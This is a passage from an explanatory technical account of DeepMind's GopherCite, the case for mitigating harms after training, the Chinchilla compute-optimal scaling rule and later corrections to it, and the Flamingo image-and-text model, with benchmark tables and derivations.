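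To get the first training examples, the team prompted ordinary Gopher to write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and kept about 5,000 that paid raters approved. Fine-tuning on these took only 60 updates. The raters then compared pairs of answers, judging whether each was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to prove it, before choosing the one they preferred. The team used 33,242 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which could be used to guide reinforcement learning or to pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same question. Menick and colleagues used only raters who agreed with the researchers' own preferences at least 85 per cent of the time, so the reward model reflected preferences close to the team's own.

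On 115 short factual questions, raters found 80 per cent of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5 per cent for answers and evidence that people had chosen. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, taken from a Reddit forum, GopherCite scored 67 per cent. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the gap between GopherCite and people on the factual questions could be chance. The best result on the factual questions came from picking the best of 64 answers by the fine-tuned model, without reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning did help with the explanations.

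GopherCite could also decline to answer. It replied "I don't know" if the reward model's score for its best answer fell below a threshold, which the operator could adjust. When it declined about 30 per cent of the questions, raters approved more than 90 per cent of its remaining factual answers and more than 80 per cent of its explanations. Its score on factual answers was then higher than the human score, but the people had answered every question.

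The method worked badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Raters judged 59 per cent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22 per cent true. Ordinary Gopher, with a simple question-and-answer prompt, gave true answers 31 per cent of the time, partly because it gave uninformative answers more often. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues explained that hardly anyone publishes a page saying the drink does not give people wings, so a system that must quote something is more likely to give the false answer.

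These scores also do not show whether quotations would protect real users. The raters were paid to read every quotation, but people in a hurry may take the presence of a quotation as proof. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time might be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it. GopherCite might have reduced or increased that danger, and finding out would have required watching people use it for their own purposes.

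### The case for dealing with harms later

GopherCite and the chatbot both left Gopher's original training unchanged and altered the model's behaviour afterwards. Rae and colleagues had argued for this approach, called downstream mitigation, in the Gopher paper. They accepted that developers should tackle some harms during the original training, including leaks of private information and poor performance in some languages, but thought it better to address many others later.

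One reason for addressing harms after training was speed. Training a large model costs so much that a developer can rarely start again to correct a mistake. A later change can need much less training, as with GopherCite's 60 updates. Facts and social values also change after a model is finished.

Another reason was that the right behaviour depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a translation program has to reproduce it if the original is abusive. A single model may also have several jobs within one application, such as writing replies and checking them. Perez and colleagues used members of the Gopher family to ask the questions, answer them and judge the answers. A model used for checking will be bad at recognising abuse if its training data contained none.

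This was DeepMind's main reason for leaving racist and sexist text in MassiveText. But purpose-built classifiers recognised abuse far better than Gopher did, which weakens the argument, because a developer could keep abusive text out of the large model's training data and use it to train a small classifier instead. This objection doesn't address DeepMind's second reason, which was that earlier research had found that filters for toxic text also remove harmless writing by and about marginalised groups, and so make a model worse for them.

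Rae and colleagues cautioned that it is an empirical question whether a particular harm is best handled later. If the later remedies fail, they wrote, the developer is stuck with the fault until it trains another model. They also accepted that DeepMind shared responsibility for making sure any application of Gopher had the remedies it needed.

Because DeepMind did not release Gopher, it could test only part of this argument. Its own staff and some paid raters could test fine-tuning, prompts, filters and GopherCite's option of declining to answer. Having no users made these tests safer, because a failed remedy did not reveal a stranger's phone number to the public.

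The team could test monitoring only partly, by building a program to detect bad replies and trying it on conversations that models or paid participants had produced. It could not learn what the public would ask or how often the program would raise a false alarm. Perez and colleagues listed a related advantage of outside attackers, who may discover a type of harm that the developer never thought to look for. For example, a classifier trained to find hate speech will not detect misinformation. Fewer mistakes also come to light when there are no users, so being able to correct them quickly is less of an advantage.

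Rae and colleagues had also named staged release, in which a developer gives a few people access first and more people later, and rules and tests written for particular applications. DeepMind could not properly try either with a model that it did not release and had not built into a product. But it could have consulted members of the groups likely to be affected by having them try the chatbot under supervision, which did not require a release. Weidinger and colleagues described working with outside communities as a future step.

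The last three areas of the catalogue were the hardest to study in this way. DeepMind's staff could have tested whether Gopher was able to write a convincing scam email, but not whether criminals would use it. An afternoon's experiment with volunteers might show that people trust a chatbot too much, but it could not show whether they come to depend on it over a year. The effects on jobs and incomes would appear only once many people were using such models.

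## Chinchilla: the training rule and how well it has held up

While some DeepMind researchers looked for faults in Gopher, others asked whether the company could have trained a better model with the same computing budget. Developers usually know this budget in advance, from how many chips they can use and for how long. Once they choose the model's size, the budget determines how much text they can train it on. A model that is too small can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has been trained on enough. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to find which size gives the lowest loss for a given budget and how that size changes as the budget grows.

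Nobody could find this by trial and error at full scale, because a laboratory could usually afford only one run of that size. The only practical method was to train many small models, look for a pattern in their losses, and extend it to larger compute budgets.

### The earlier answer

Most developers had taken their answer from an OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan et al. (2020) found that loss falls in a regular way as models, datasets and the amount of computing grow. They recommended training very large models on a fairly modest amount of text and stopping long before the models had finished improving. An appendix estimates that, compared with training a model almost until it stops improving, this approach reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65 per cent less computing.

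For ten times the compute, the rule from Kaplan et al. makes the model about 5.5 times larger and trains it on 1.8 times as much text. If the compute budget is C, the best number of parameters grows as C^a and the best number of tokens as C^b. The exponents add up to one because parameters times tokens has to grow in proportion to the budget. Kaplan et al. found a = 0.73 and b = 0.27.

Developers therefore made their models larger but hardly changed the amount of training text. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were each trained on 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. That is 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3, 1.1 for Gopher and 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG.

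Hoffmann and colleagues thought the rule was wrong because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Developers usually raise it over a short warm-up and then lower it gradually so that the weights settle by the end of the run. Kaplan et al. used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models and recorded the losses along the way. A model stopped after 10 billion tokens still had almost the full learning rate, so its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule planned to end there. In DeepMind's own tests, a schedule more than 25 per cent too long clearly harmed the final model, but these tests did not show that the schedule changed the best split between model size and data.

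Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that directly with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan et al.'s result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected the suspected faults one after another. The table gives their results on a public collection of web text.

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
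|---|---|
| As in Kaplan et al. | 0.835 |
| Also counting the arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run | 0.571 |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up, with settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 |

(The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan et al. had first found 0.88 and then adjusted it for the number of tokens in each update.)

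The fall in the learning rate, which DeepMind had blamed, made little difference. In the last row, the learning rate never falls, and the result still matches DeepMind's. The schedule did skew Kaplan et al.'s result, but mainly through its warm-up, which lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. The smallest models reached their best stopping point before the warm-up ended, so they had to train on extra text to get past it. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need a lot of text. Larger budgets, which went past the warm-up, seemed to need only a little more, so most of the extra compute seemed best used on larger models.

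The last layer mattered because Kaplan et al. had left it out of their count of operations. Porian and colleagues estimate that this understated the computation by about 10 per cent for their larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Pearce and Song found a related effect in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). They generated artificial results from DeepMind's formula, counted parameters as Kaplan et al. had, kept to small models, and got an exponent close to 0.73. DeepMind was right to reject the old rule, but its explanation of the error was mostly mistaken, as outsiders showed with their own training runs.

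### Three estimates from over 400 training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

For the first estimate, DeepMind's researchers trained models of various sizes, up to 10 billion parameters, on four schedules each, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest. Each run produced a curve of loss against operations used. At each of 1,500 compute budgets, the researchers found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and amount of training text. Lines fitted to these points gave an exponent of 0.50 for both quantities.

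The second estimate used equal-compute curves. The team fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving smaller models more text so that they used the same compute as larger ones. At each budget, the losses formed a valley when plotted against model size. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and drew a line through the nine lowest points. The exponents were 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data.

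For the third, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs. It gave 0.46 and 0.54.

| Method | Exponent for size | Exponent for data | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest points of the training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Equal-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | just over 60 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| Kaplan et al. | 0.73 | 0.27 | nearly 500 billion |

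The second figure in the last column is interpolated from the paper's tables. The figure for Kaplan et al. is extrapolated from Hoffmann and colleagues' calculation that the old rule would call for 4.68 billion parameters at 10²¹ operations. Gopher's budget was 576 times as large.

With exponents of one half, model size and training text both grow with the square root of compute. A compute budget ten times larger should therefore go to a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The number of tokens per parameter then stays the same at every budget. By DeepMind's estimates it is about 20, and "20 tokens per parameter" became the popular form of the rule.

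The team checked this on a small scale before training Chinchilla. Using 10²¹ operations each, they trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the old rule gave, and one of 2.80 billion, close to the size their own rule gave. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. They also repeated the equal-compute analysis on two other datasets. The exponent for model size was 0.50 on the web pages of C4 and 0.53 on program code, so the result did not depend on the mix of text in MassiveText.

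### Deriving the best split

The formula for the loss has three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues used a computer search to find the five constants that best matched their runs.

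To find the best split for a budget C, replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where a small change in N makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero and simplifying gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss would fall if the model had one per cent more parameters, and the right side how much it would fall with one per cent more text. If the right side is larger, the developer should shrink the model and spend the savings on text. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives

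N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are exactly one half.

The paper's appendix gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, one can apply the formula to both of DeepMind's models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
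| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss from limited size (406.4/N^0.34) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text (410.7/D^0.28) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total, including 1.69 for E | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Almost all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from being trained on too little text. One per cent more text would have reduced its loss about four times as much as one per cent more parameters. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, which adds 0.03 to the loss, but its extra training text takes off 0.09.

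These losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. Gopher's loss of 1.99 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 13.6 per cent, and Chinchilla's 1.94 corresponds to 14.4 per cent. The difference is small for a single token, but a language model makes this prediction at every token, and small gains in loss can go with large gains on exams, as Chinchilla's results showed.

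By the 6ND estimate, Chinchilla also had 17 per cent more compute. If DeepMind had spent that much more on text for Gopher, the formula would put Gopher's loss at 1.98, so most of the gap comes from the better split. (DeepMind's own, higher counts of Gopher's operations bring the two budgets closer still.)

The same constants also give the ideal model for Chinchilla's compute budget. It would have about 32 billion parameters and train on 3.0 trillion tokens, more than all of MassiveText. Its predicted loss is 1.93, less than 0.01 below Chinchilla's. Loss changes so little around the best size that a developer can miss it by a factor of two and lose very little. This also makes the exact ratio of tokens to parameters hard to measure, which is the source of much of the later dispute about the rule.

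### What Chinchilla could do

Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion parameters, the top of the range given by their three estimates, partly because of how much text they had and partly for computing efficiency. The model beat Gopher on most tests.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
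| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), after ten solved examples | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory), after 64 solved examples | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU score as 67.5 per cent. Either figure is higher than the 63.4 per cent that forecasters had predicted on average for June 2023, and Chinchilla achieved it 15 months earlier, in March 2022. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. In high-school mathematics it scored 31.9 per cent, up from Gopher's 23.7 but still not far above guessing. Better training on the same kind of text had helped much more with knowledge and reading than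 with calculation.

Chinchilla also needed less computation and memory to run than Gopher. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla needed about 140 billion operations per token and Gopher about 560 billion. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, a quarter of the space Gopher's need.

Some of the improvement came from changes other than the new split. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and kept a more precise copy of the weights, which avoided the rounding mistake in Gopher's training. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the new setup clearly beat the old one. The team also changed how it cut text into tokens and found that this helped with mathematics and chemistry. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla,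 with nothing in between. The comparison supports the rule but can't show exactly how much of the improvement came from it.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that contribution from the fitted formulas instead. Replacing the rule of Kaplan et al. with DeepMind's cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by a factor of four for models the size of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

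Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as many tokens as Gopher, so there were more chances for test questions to appear in its training text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave less weight to tests of text prediction, but they considered leakage less of a concern for MMLU. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) deliberately put test questions into the training text of small models. Their largest model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla. It scored 68 per cent on questions that appeared four times in its training text and 52 per cent on questions that never appeared. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained a small model for much longer on other text. Leaked questions can therefore matter at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, though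 nobody has run the experiment on a model as large as Chinchilla.

The results on bias and toxicity were mixed. Chinchilla was better than Gopher at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but it improved by 8.3 percentage points for female pronouns and only 3.2 for male ones. Without a prompt, both models produced little toxic text, and in about equal amounts. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that predicting text better does not necessarily make a model more toxic.

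### The model card

Chinchilla's model card, dated March 2022, repeats the decision on Gopher in the same words, saying that the model is for DeepMind's researchers and that the company will not make it public. Again, it gives no reason. The intended and excluded uses also match Gopher's, except that the intended uses now include research on how language models change with scale. The card also says the model is not meant to inform decisions "central to human life or flourishing".

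The risk discussion in Chinchilla's model card relies heavily on the Gopher paper and DeepMind's catalogue of harms, because Chinchilla and Gopher were trained on the same text.

The paper gives much more detail about the method. It lists the layers and dimensions of 50 model designs and describes the fitting procedure fully enough for others to copy. Other developers could apply the rule without Chinchilla's weights, and many did. But the paper gives the loss of each training run only as a coloured dot in a chart, and anyone who wanted to check the fit needed the numbers.

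### Reading the data off a chart

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, four researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to repeat the third estimate (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). They converted the chart in the original paper into a format that records the position and colour of every dot. The position gave each model's size and the operations used to train it, and the colour gave the loss, but only to within about 0.01 because the colour scale had 256 shades. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs and left out five that the formula fitted badly, in which the models had extremely little training text for their size.

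Fitting the formula to the other 240 gave different constants:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for size (a) | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The original constants fitted the recovered data much worse. Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes, one of which was rounding. The original paper printed β as 0.28, but comments left in its source files gave 0.2849. That rounding makes the third term of the formula about 13 per cent too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded values, most of the mismatch disappeared.

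The other was a mistake in the search for the best constants. The search program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when a further step barely reduces the error. DeepMind's team had given it the average error over all 400 runs instead of the sum, which made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this publicly after the first version of the critique appeared.

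The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported such a narrow 80 per cent confidence interval for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team had estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to random samples of the runs. Each refit also stopped early, close to where it had started, so the results hardly varied. The corrected interval is about 50 times wider.

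These corrections strengthened the case for the 20-token rule. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which matched neither DeepMind's other two estimates nor the way it trained Chinchilla. The corrected formula implies about 20. For Chinchilla's compute budget, it gives an ideal model of 73 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind built.

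With the corrected constants, the worked example above gives predicted losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap less than half as large as before. Chinchilla is still ahead, but under the corrected formula the new split explains less of its success on exams. The better optimiser and more precise weights may have mattered more than readers of the original paper would have thought.

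Outsiders could find the mistake only because the paper's chart happened to be in a format that preserved the exact positions of its points. If DeepMind had released a table of the losses, about 400 in all, anyone could have repeated the fit in an afternoon, and the table would have revealed nothing about the weights or the training text. Before the mistake came to light, other researchers had used the faulty constants in theories of why scaling works and in calculations of how to spend money on training.

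### Small models trained for longer

The rule minimises the cost of training, but a developer with many users also pays every time the model reads or writes a token. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this to the budget:

Total operations = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × U

U is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime. Each token takes two operations per parameter, instead of the six needed in training, because the model no longer has to calculate corrections to its parameters. Gopher would have used as many operations to process its first 900 billion tokens for users as it had used in training.

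Both terms contain N, so a smaller model saves money on every token, and the developer can train it for longer to make up for its size. Sardana and colleagues searched for the combination of N and D that minimised the total for a given loss. In one example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same loss costs more at first but saves 17 per cent overall. If the developer instead plans a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text saves 28 per cent.

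Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, the only one they trained that far, and at 1,000 for larger ones. Some researchers had doubted that a small model could keep improving for so long.

The estimated savings are probably somewhat too high. Sardana and colleagues calculated them with DeepMind's published constants, including the faulty β. Their own runs also showed that a formula fitted only to runs below 100 tokens per parameter overstates how much more text helps. The method also requires the developer to predict demand before training. But whatever the exact constants, any amount of use makes a smaller model more attractive.

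Developers were already training models on far more data than the rule suggests. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200 tokens per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version, the same size as Chinchilla. Bordt and colleagues calculated that the open model OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times as much data as the rule suggests, and noted that almost all recent models of about 7 billion parameters were similar. They measured their own training runs in multiples of "Chinchilla", the amount of data the rule suggests for a model's size.

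This doesn't contradict DeepMind's result, because Hoffmann and colleagues were looking for the lowest loss for a given training budget. They also pointed out that a smaller model would be cheaper to run. DeepMind had no outside users for Chinchilla, so its calculation left out the cost of serving them.

### Twenty tokens per parameter in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently examined how strongly DeepMind's own data supports the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, and whether it holds for other training data and larger compute budgets.

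In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the number of parameters in each of the Chinchilla paper's 50 model designs from its layers and dimensions. Every result differed from the printed figure, by 7.4 per cent on average and 15.2 per cent at most. A slightly different formula matched 44 of the 50. When they repeated the fit with all three sets of sizes, the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. The rule also survived fairly large errors that they introduced on purpose, but the best ratio drifted with the compute budget when they added the same number of parameters to every model or exaggerated the differences between small and large ones. They used the fitting code of Besiroglu and colleagues, because the Chinchilla paper's table of losses was still missing three years after publication.

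The equal-compute method also introduces an error by fitting a parabola to each valley. A real valley is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this shifts the answer by only a few per cent with DeepMind's published constants and perfect data. The error grows when the models tested cover a wide range of sizes or are not centred on the best one.

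Czech and colleagues then applied the method to the test runs that Meta had published for Llama 3, again reading points off a chart. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave a figure for training text about 60 per cent higher than the fitted formula did. They estimated that the difference would waste 6.5 per cent of the budget, or about $1.4 million. Most of the discrepancy disappeared when they removed badly placed runs. In the same comparison on DeepMind's own data, the estimated waste was 38 per cent at Chinchilla's budget, or 12.5 per cent after the same clean-up, so the two methods' results differ more than their similar exponents suggest. They recommend the fitted formula, provided that the search for its constants runs to the end.

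How far a scaling law can be extrapolated depends on the training runs used to fit it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) describes a test of whether a set of runs covers a wide enough range of tokens per parameter. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed, including three in which every run had the same ratio. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), an earlier survey of more than 50 papers, found that many left out details needed to reproduce the work, and that small choices in the fitting could change the conclusion.

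The number itself is not a constant of nature. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes a theory in which both terms of the loss fall with the cube root, so that α and β are each one third. Size and data should then grow together, as DeepMind found, and the loss formula becomes

L = E + A/N^(1/3) + B/D^(1/3)

The best split satisfies D/N = (B/A)³. This ratio is the same at every budget, but the cube makes it very sensitive to A and B, which depend on the text and the design of the model. If B rises by a quarter relative to A, the best ratio almost doubles. This would help explain why other groups have found different numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that better text called for fewer tokens per parameter. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the ratio should count bytes instead of tokens, since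 the amount of text in a token depends on how the developer cuts it up.

The best ratio may also change with the budget. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports that for models trained on descriptions of molecules, the best ratio falls steadily as the budget grows, though only for very small budgets of up to 10¹⁸ operations. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form for the loss formula and compares it with DeepMind's on a collection of training runs called Farseer. When extrapolating beyond the fitted runs, the new formula's errors were about a third as large as those of DeepMind's in one test and a sixth as large in another, though elsewhere the two did almost equally well.

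These uncertainties matter most to developers of the biggest models. Small and medium-sized models now routinely get far more text than the rule requires, but Czech and colleagues write that developers still often train the largest model in a family close to the compute-optimal point. Even for DeepMind's own runs, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio at 10²⁶ operations to between 4 and 40. A developer with a budget that large has good reason to refit the formula to its own text and test runs before relying on the number 20.

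## Flamingo: a model that answers questions about images and video

Chinchilla can only read text. To make Flamingo, Alayrac and colleagues connected it to a network that processes images, so that a user could put pictures or short videos into a prompt and get text back. They wanted few-shot prompting to work for images as it did for text. At the time, developers usually had to fine-tune a model on thousands of labelled examples to answer questions about photographs, and start again for the next task.

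A prompt for Flamingo might contain a photograph of a cat followed by a caption, a photograph of elephants followed by a caption, and then a third photograph without one. The model continues the pattern by writing the missing caption. If the examples contain questions and answers instead of captions, it answers a question about the last photograph.

### From a picture to 64 visual tokens

Flamingo predicts text one token at a time, as Chinchilla does, but each prediction also depends on the images so far:

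P(text given images) = product over all positions of P(next token | earlier text, images so far)

The first component is an image network with 435 million parameters. DeepMind trained it separately, alongside a small text network, on pictures with captions. For each batch of 16,384 pairs, a program computed the similarity s between every picture and every caption, and turned the similarities into probabilities:

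P(caption i | picture i) = exp(β × sᵢᵢ) / [exp(β × sᵢ₁) + … + exp(β × sᵢₙ)]

Here n is the number of captions in the batch, and β is a learned number that sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best match. Training raised the probability of the right caption for each picture and of the right picture for each caption. To do well at this, the image network had to record what distinguishes one scene from another. The team then discarded the text network and froze the image network.

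For each picture, the image network produces a grid of features, which are lists of numbers describing different parts of the picture. A video produces one grid per frame, so it can have several thousand features. Passing all of them to a language model would take a lot of memory and computation.

The Perceiver Resampler, a network of 194 million parameters, reduces these features to 64 visual tokens. It starts with 64 lists of numbers, learned in training, that are the same for every input. In an operation called attention, it compares each list with all the features, gives more weight to those that match it well, and adds their weighted average to the list. After six layers of attention, the 64 lists summarize that picture or video. The output is the same size for a single photograph as for the 30 frames the team used when testing videos.

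### Feeding the visual tokens into Chinchilla

Alayrac and colleagues inserted 12 new layers among Chinchilla's 80, the first at the beginning and the rest at intervals of seven. Together the new layers have about 10 billion parameters. In each new layer, every text token uses attention to collect information from the visual tokens, and the result passes to Chinchilla's next original layer.

The new layers start with random weights, so at first their output is noise. If that noise reached Chinchilla's layers, it would disrupt a model that already writes well. Each new layer therefore has gates, which work like this:

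new value = old value + tanh(α) × contribution of the new layer

The number α is learned, and the function tanh keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1. Because α starts at zero and tanh(0) is zero, the new layers initially have no effect, and Flamingo's predictions are identical to Chinchilla's when training begins. α can still learn at this point, because a small change in it would change the loss. Once α has moved away from zero, the other weights in the new layers begin to learn too. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, the multiplier quickly moved away from zero in every layer. Removing it made training unstable and lowered the model's average score by 4.2 points.

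Each piece of text can attend directly only to the image just before it. When the team let text attend to all earlier images, the score fell by 7.2 points, possibly because the model had no clear way to tell the images apart. Numbering the images was less reliable than restricting attention. The restriction also makes longer prompts possible. Flamingo trained on at most five images at a time from each web page, but it could use 32 examples in a test because each piece of text still attended directly to only 64 visual tokens. Information from earlier images passes into the text that follows each one, and Chinchilla's own layers let later text attend to that text.

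### The training data and who could have it

Alayrac and colleagues trained Flamingo on four collections from the web, none of them labelled by people for machine learning.

| Collection | Contents | Size | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3W | Web pages with text and images in their original order | 43 million pages, 185 million images | 1.0 |
| ALIGN | Images with the short descriptions that websites attach to them | 1.8 billion pairs | 0.2 |
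| LTIP | Images with longer descriptions | 312 million pairs | 0.2 |
| VTP | Videos of about 22 seconds with descriptions | 27 million pairs | 0.03 |

M3W's web pages resemble few-shot prompts because they alternate images with related text. But a web page doesn't indicate which image a sentence describes. "This is my dog!" may appear above or below the photograph of the dog. During training, DeepMind randomly matched the text on each page with either the previous image or the next one, which worked slightly better than using the same rule for every page.

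The descriptions in LTIP and VTP came from fewer than ten websites, which the team picked for their quality. In a test with small image networks, LTIP gave better results than ALIGN, although ALIGN is almost six times as large, and using both gave better results than using either alone.

None of the four datasets was available to outsiders. DeepMind said in its data sheets for M3W, LTIP and VTP that it would not distribute the datasets to third parties. The fourth, ALIGN, belonged to Google, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the private datasets. Kakao Brain's *COYO-ALIGN*, an imitation of Google's ALIGN model, used a different set of images because Google had not released the original dataset.

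To measure how much each part of the recipe mattered, the team retrained the 3-billion-parameter version with one change at a time and tested it on five tasks, with four examples in each prompt. The scores below are averages, where 100 would mean matching the best specially trained system on every task.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 70.7 |
| No videos | 67.3 |
| Public LAION-400M images and captions in place of ALIGN and LTIP | 66.4 |
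| OpenAI's public CLIP image network in place of DeepMind's | 64.9 |
| Both public replacements together | 64.9 |
| Language model trained further instead of frozen | 62.7 |
| No captioned images | 60.9 |
| Language model trained from scratch | 57.8 |
| No web pages | 53.4 |

The web pages mattered most, and in 2022 no similar collection was public. Replacing the captioned images or the image network with a public substitute lowered the score by less than six points. Freezing the language model also mattered a lot. When the team let its weights change, the model lost some of what it had learned from text. Its score on questions that need outside knowledge fell from 42.1 to 33.7, while its score for describing videos hardly moved.

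### Sixteen tasks

The full Flamingo beat every earlier few-shot method on all 16 main tasks with as few as four examples. Alayrac and colleagues also compared it with systems that other groups had fine-tuned for a single task, often on thousands of labelled examples or more. With 32 examples, Flamingo beat these systems on six tasks and did worse on nine. The remaining task had no fine-tuned system to compare with.

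| Task | Flamingo, 32 examples | Best specially trained system | Flamingo after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 57.8 | 54.4 | not tried |
| VQAv2 (questions about what a picture shows) | 67.6 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| MSRVTTQA (questions about videos) | 31.0 | 46.8 | 47.4 |
| HatefulMemes (recognising hateful memes) | 70.0 | 79.1 | 86.6 |
| COCO (captions for photographs) | 113.8 | 143.3 | 138.1 |
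| YouCook2 (descriptions of cooking videos) | 86.8 | 138.7 | 118.6 |

(The captioning scores measure overlap with captions that people wrote, and can exceed 100. For VQAv2, HatefulMemes and COCO, the third column leaves out systems that combined several models or trained directly on the scoring formula. The best of those scored 81.3, 84.6 and 149.6.)

The method was strong on OKVQA and weaker on VQAv2. An OKVQA question can't be answered from the picture alone, so the knowledge Chinchilla gained from text is a large advantage. Most VQAv2 questions ask about the scene itself, and a system trained on many similar questions did better on them. The team then fine-tuned Flamingo on all nine tasks where it had been behind, and it set new records on five, including VQAv2.

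Larger versions of Flamingo consistently scored higher. On OKVQA, the versions with 3, 9 and 80 billion parameters scored 45.9, 51.0 and 57.8. The benefit of including examples in the prompt varied more. Going from no examples to 32 raised the 9-billion-parameter version's score from 28.8 to 44.0 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, but only from 31.8 to 32.6 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. (Even the "no examples" prompts contained two sample texts with their images removed.) Alayrac and colleagues suggested that examples mainly indicate which task the model should do, which would explain why they help little with an ability the model lacks.

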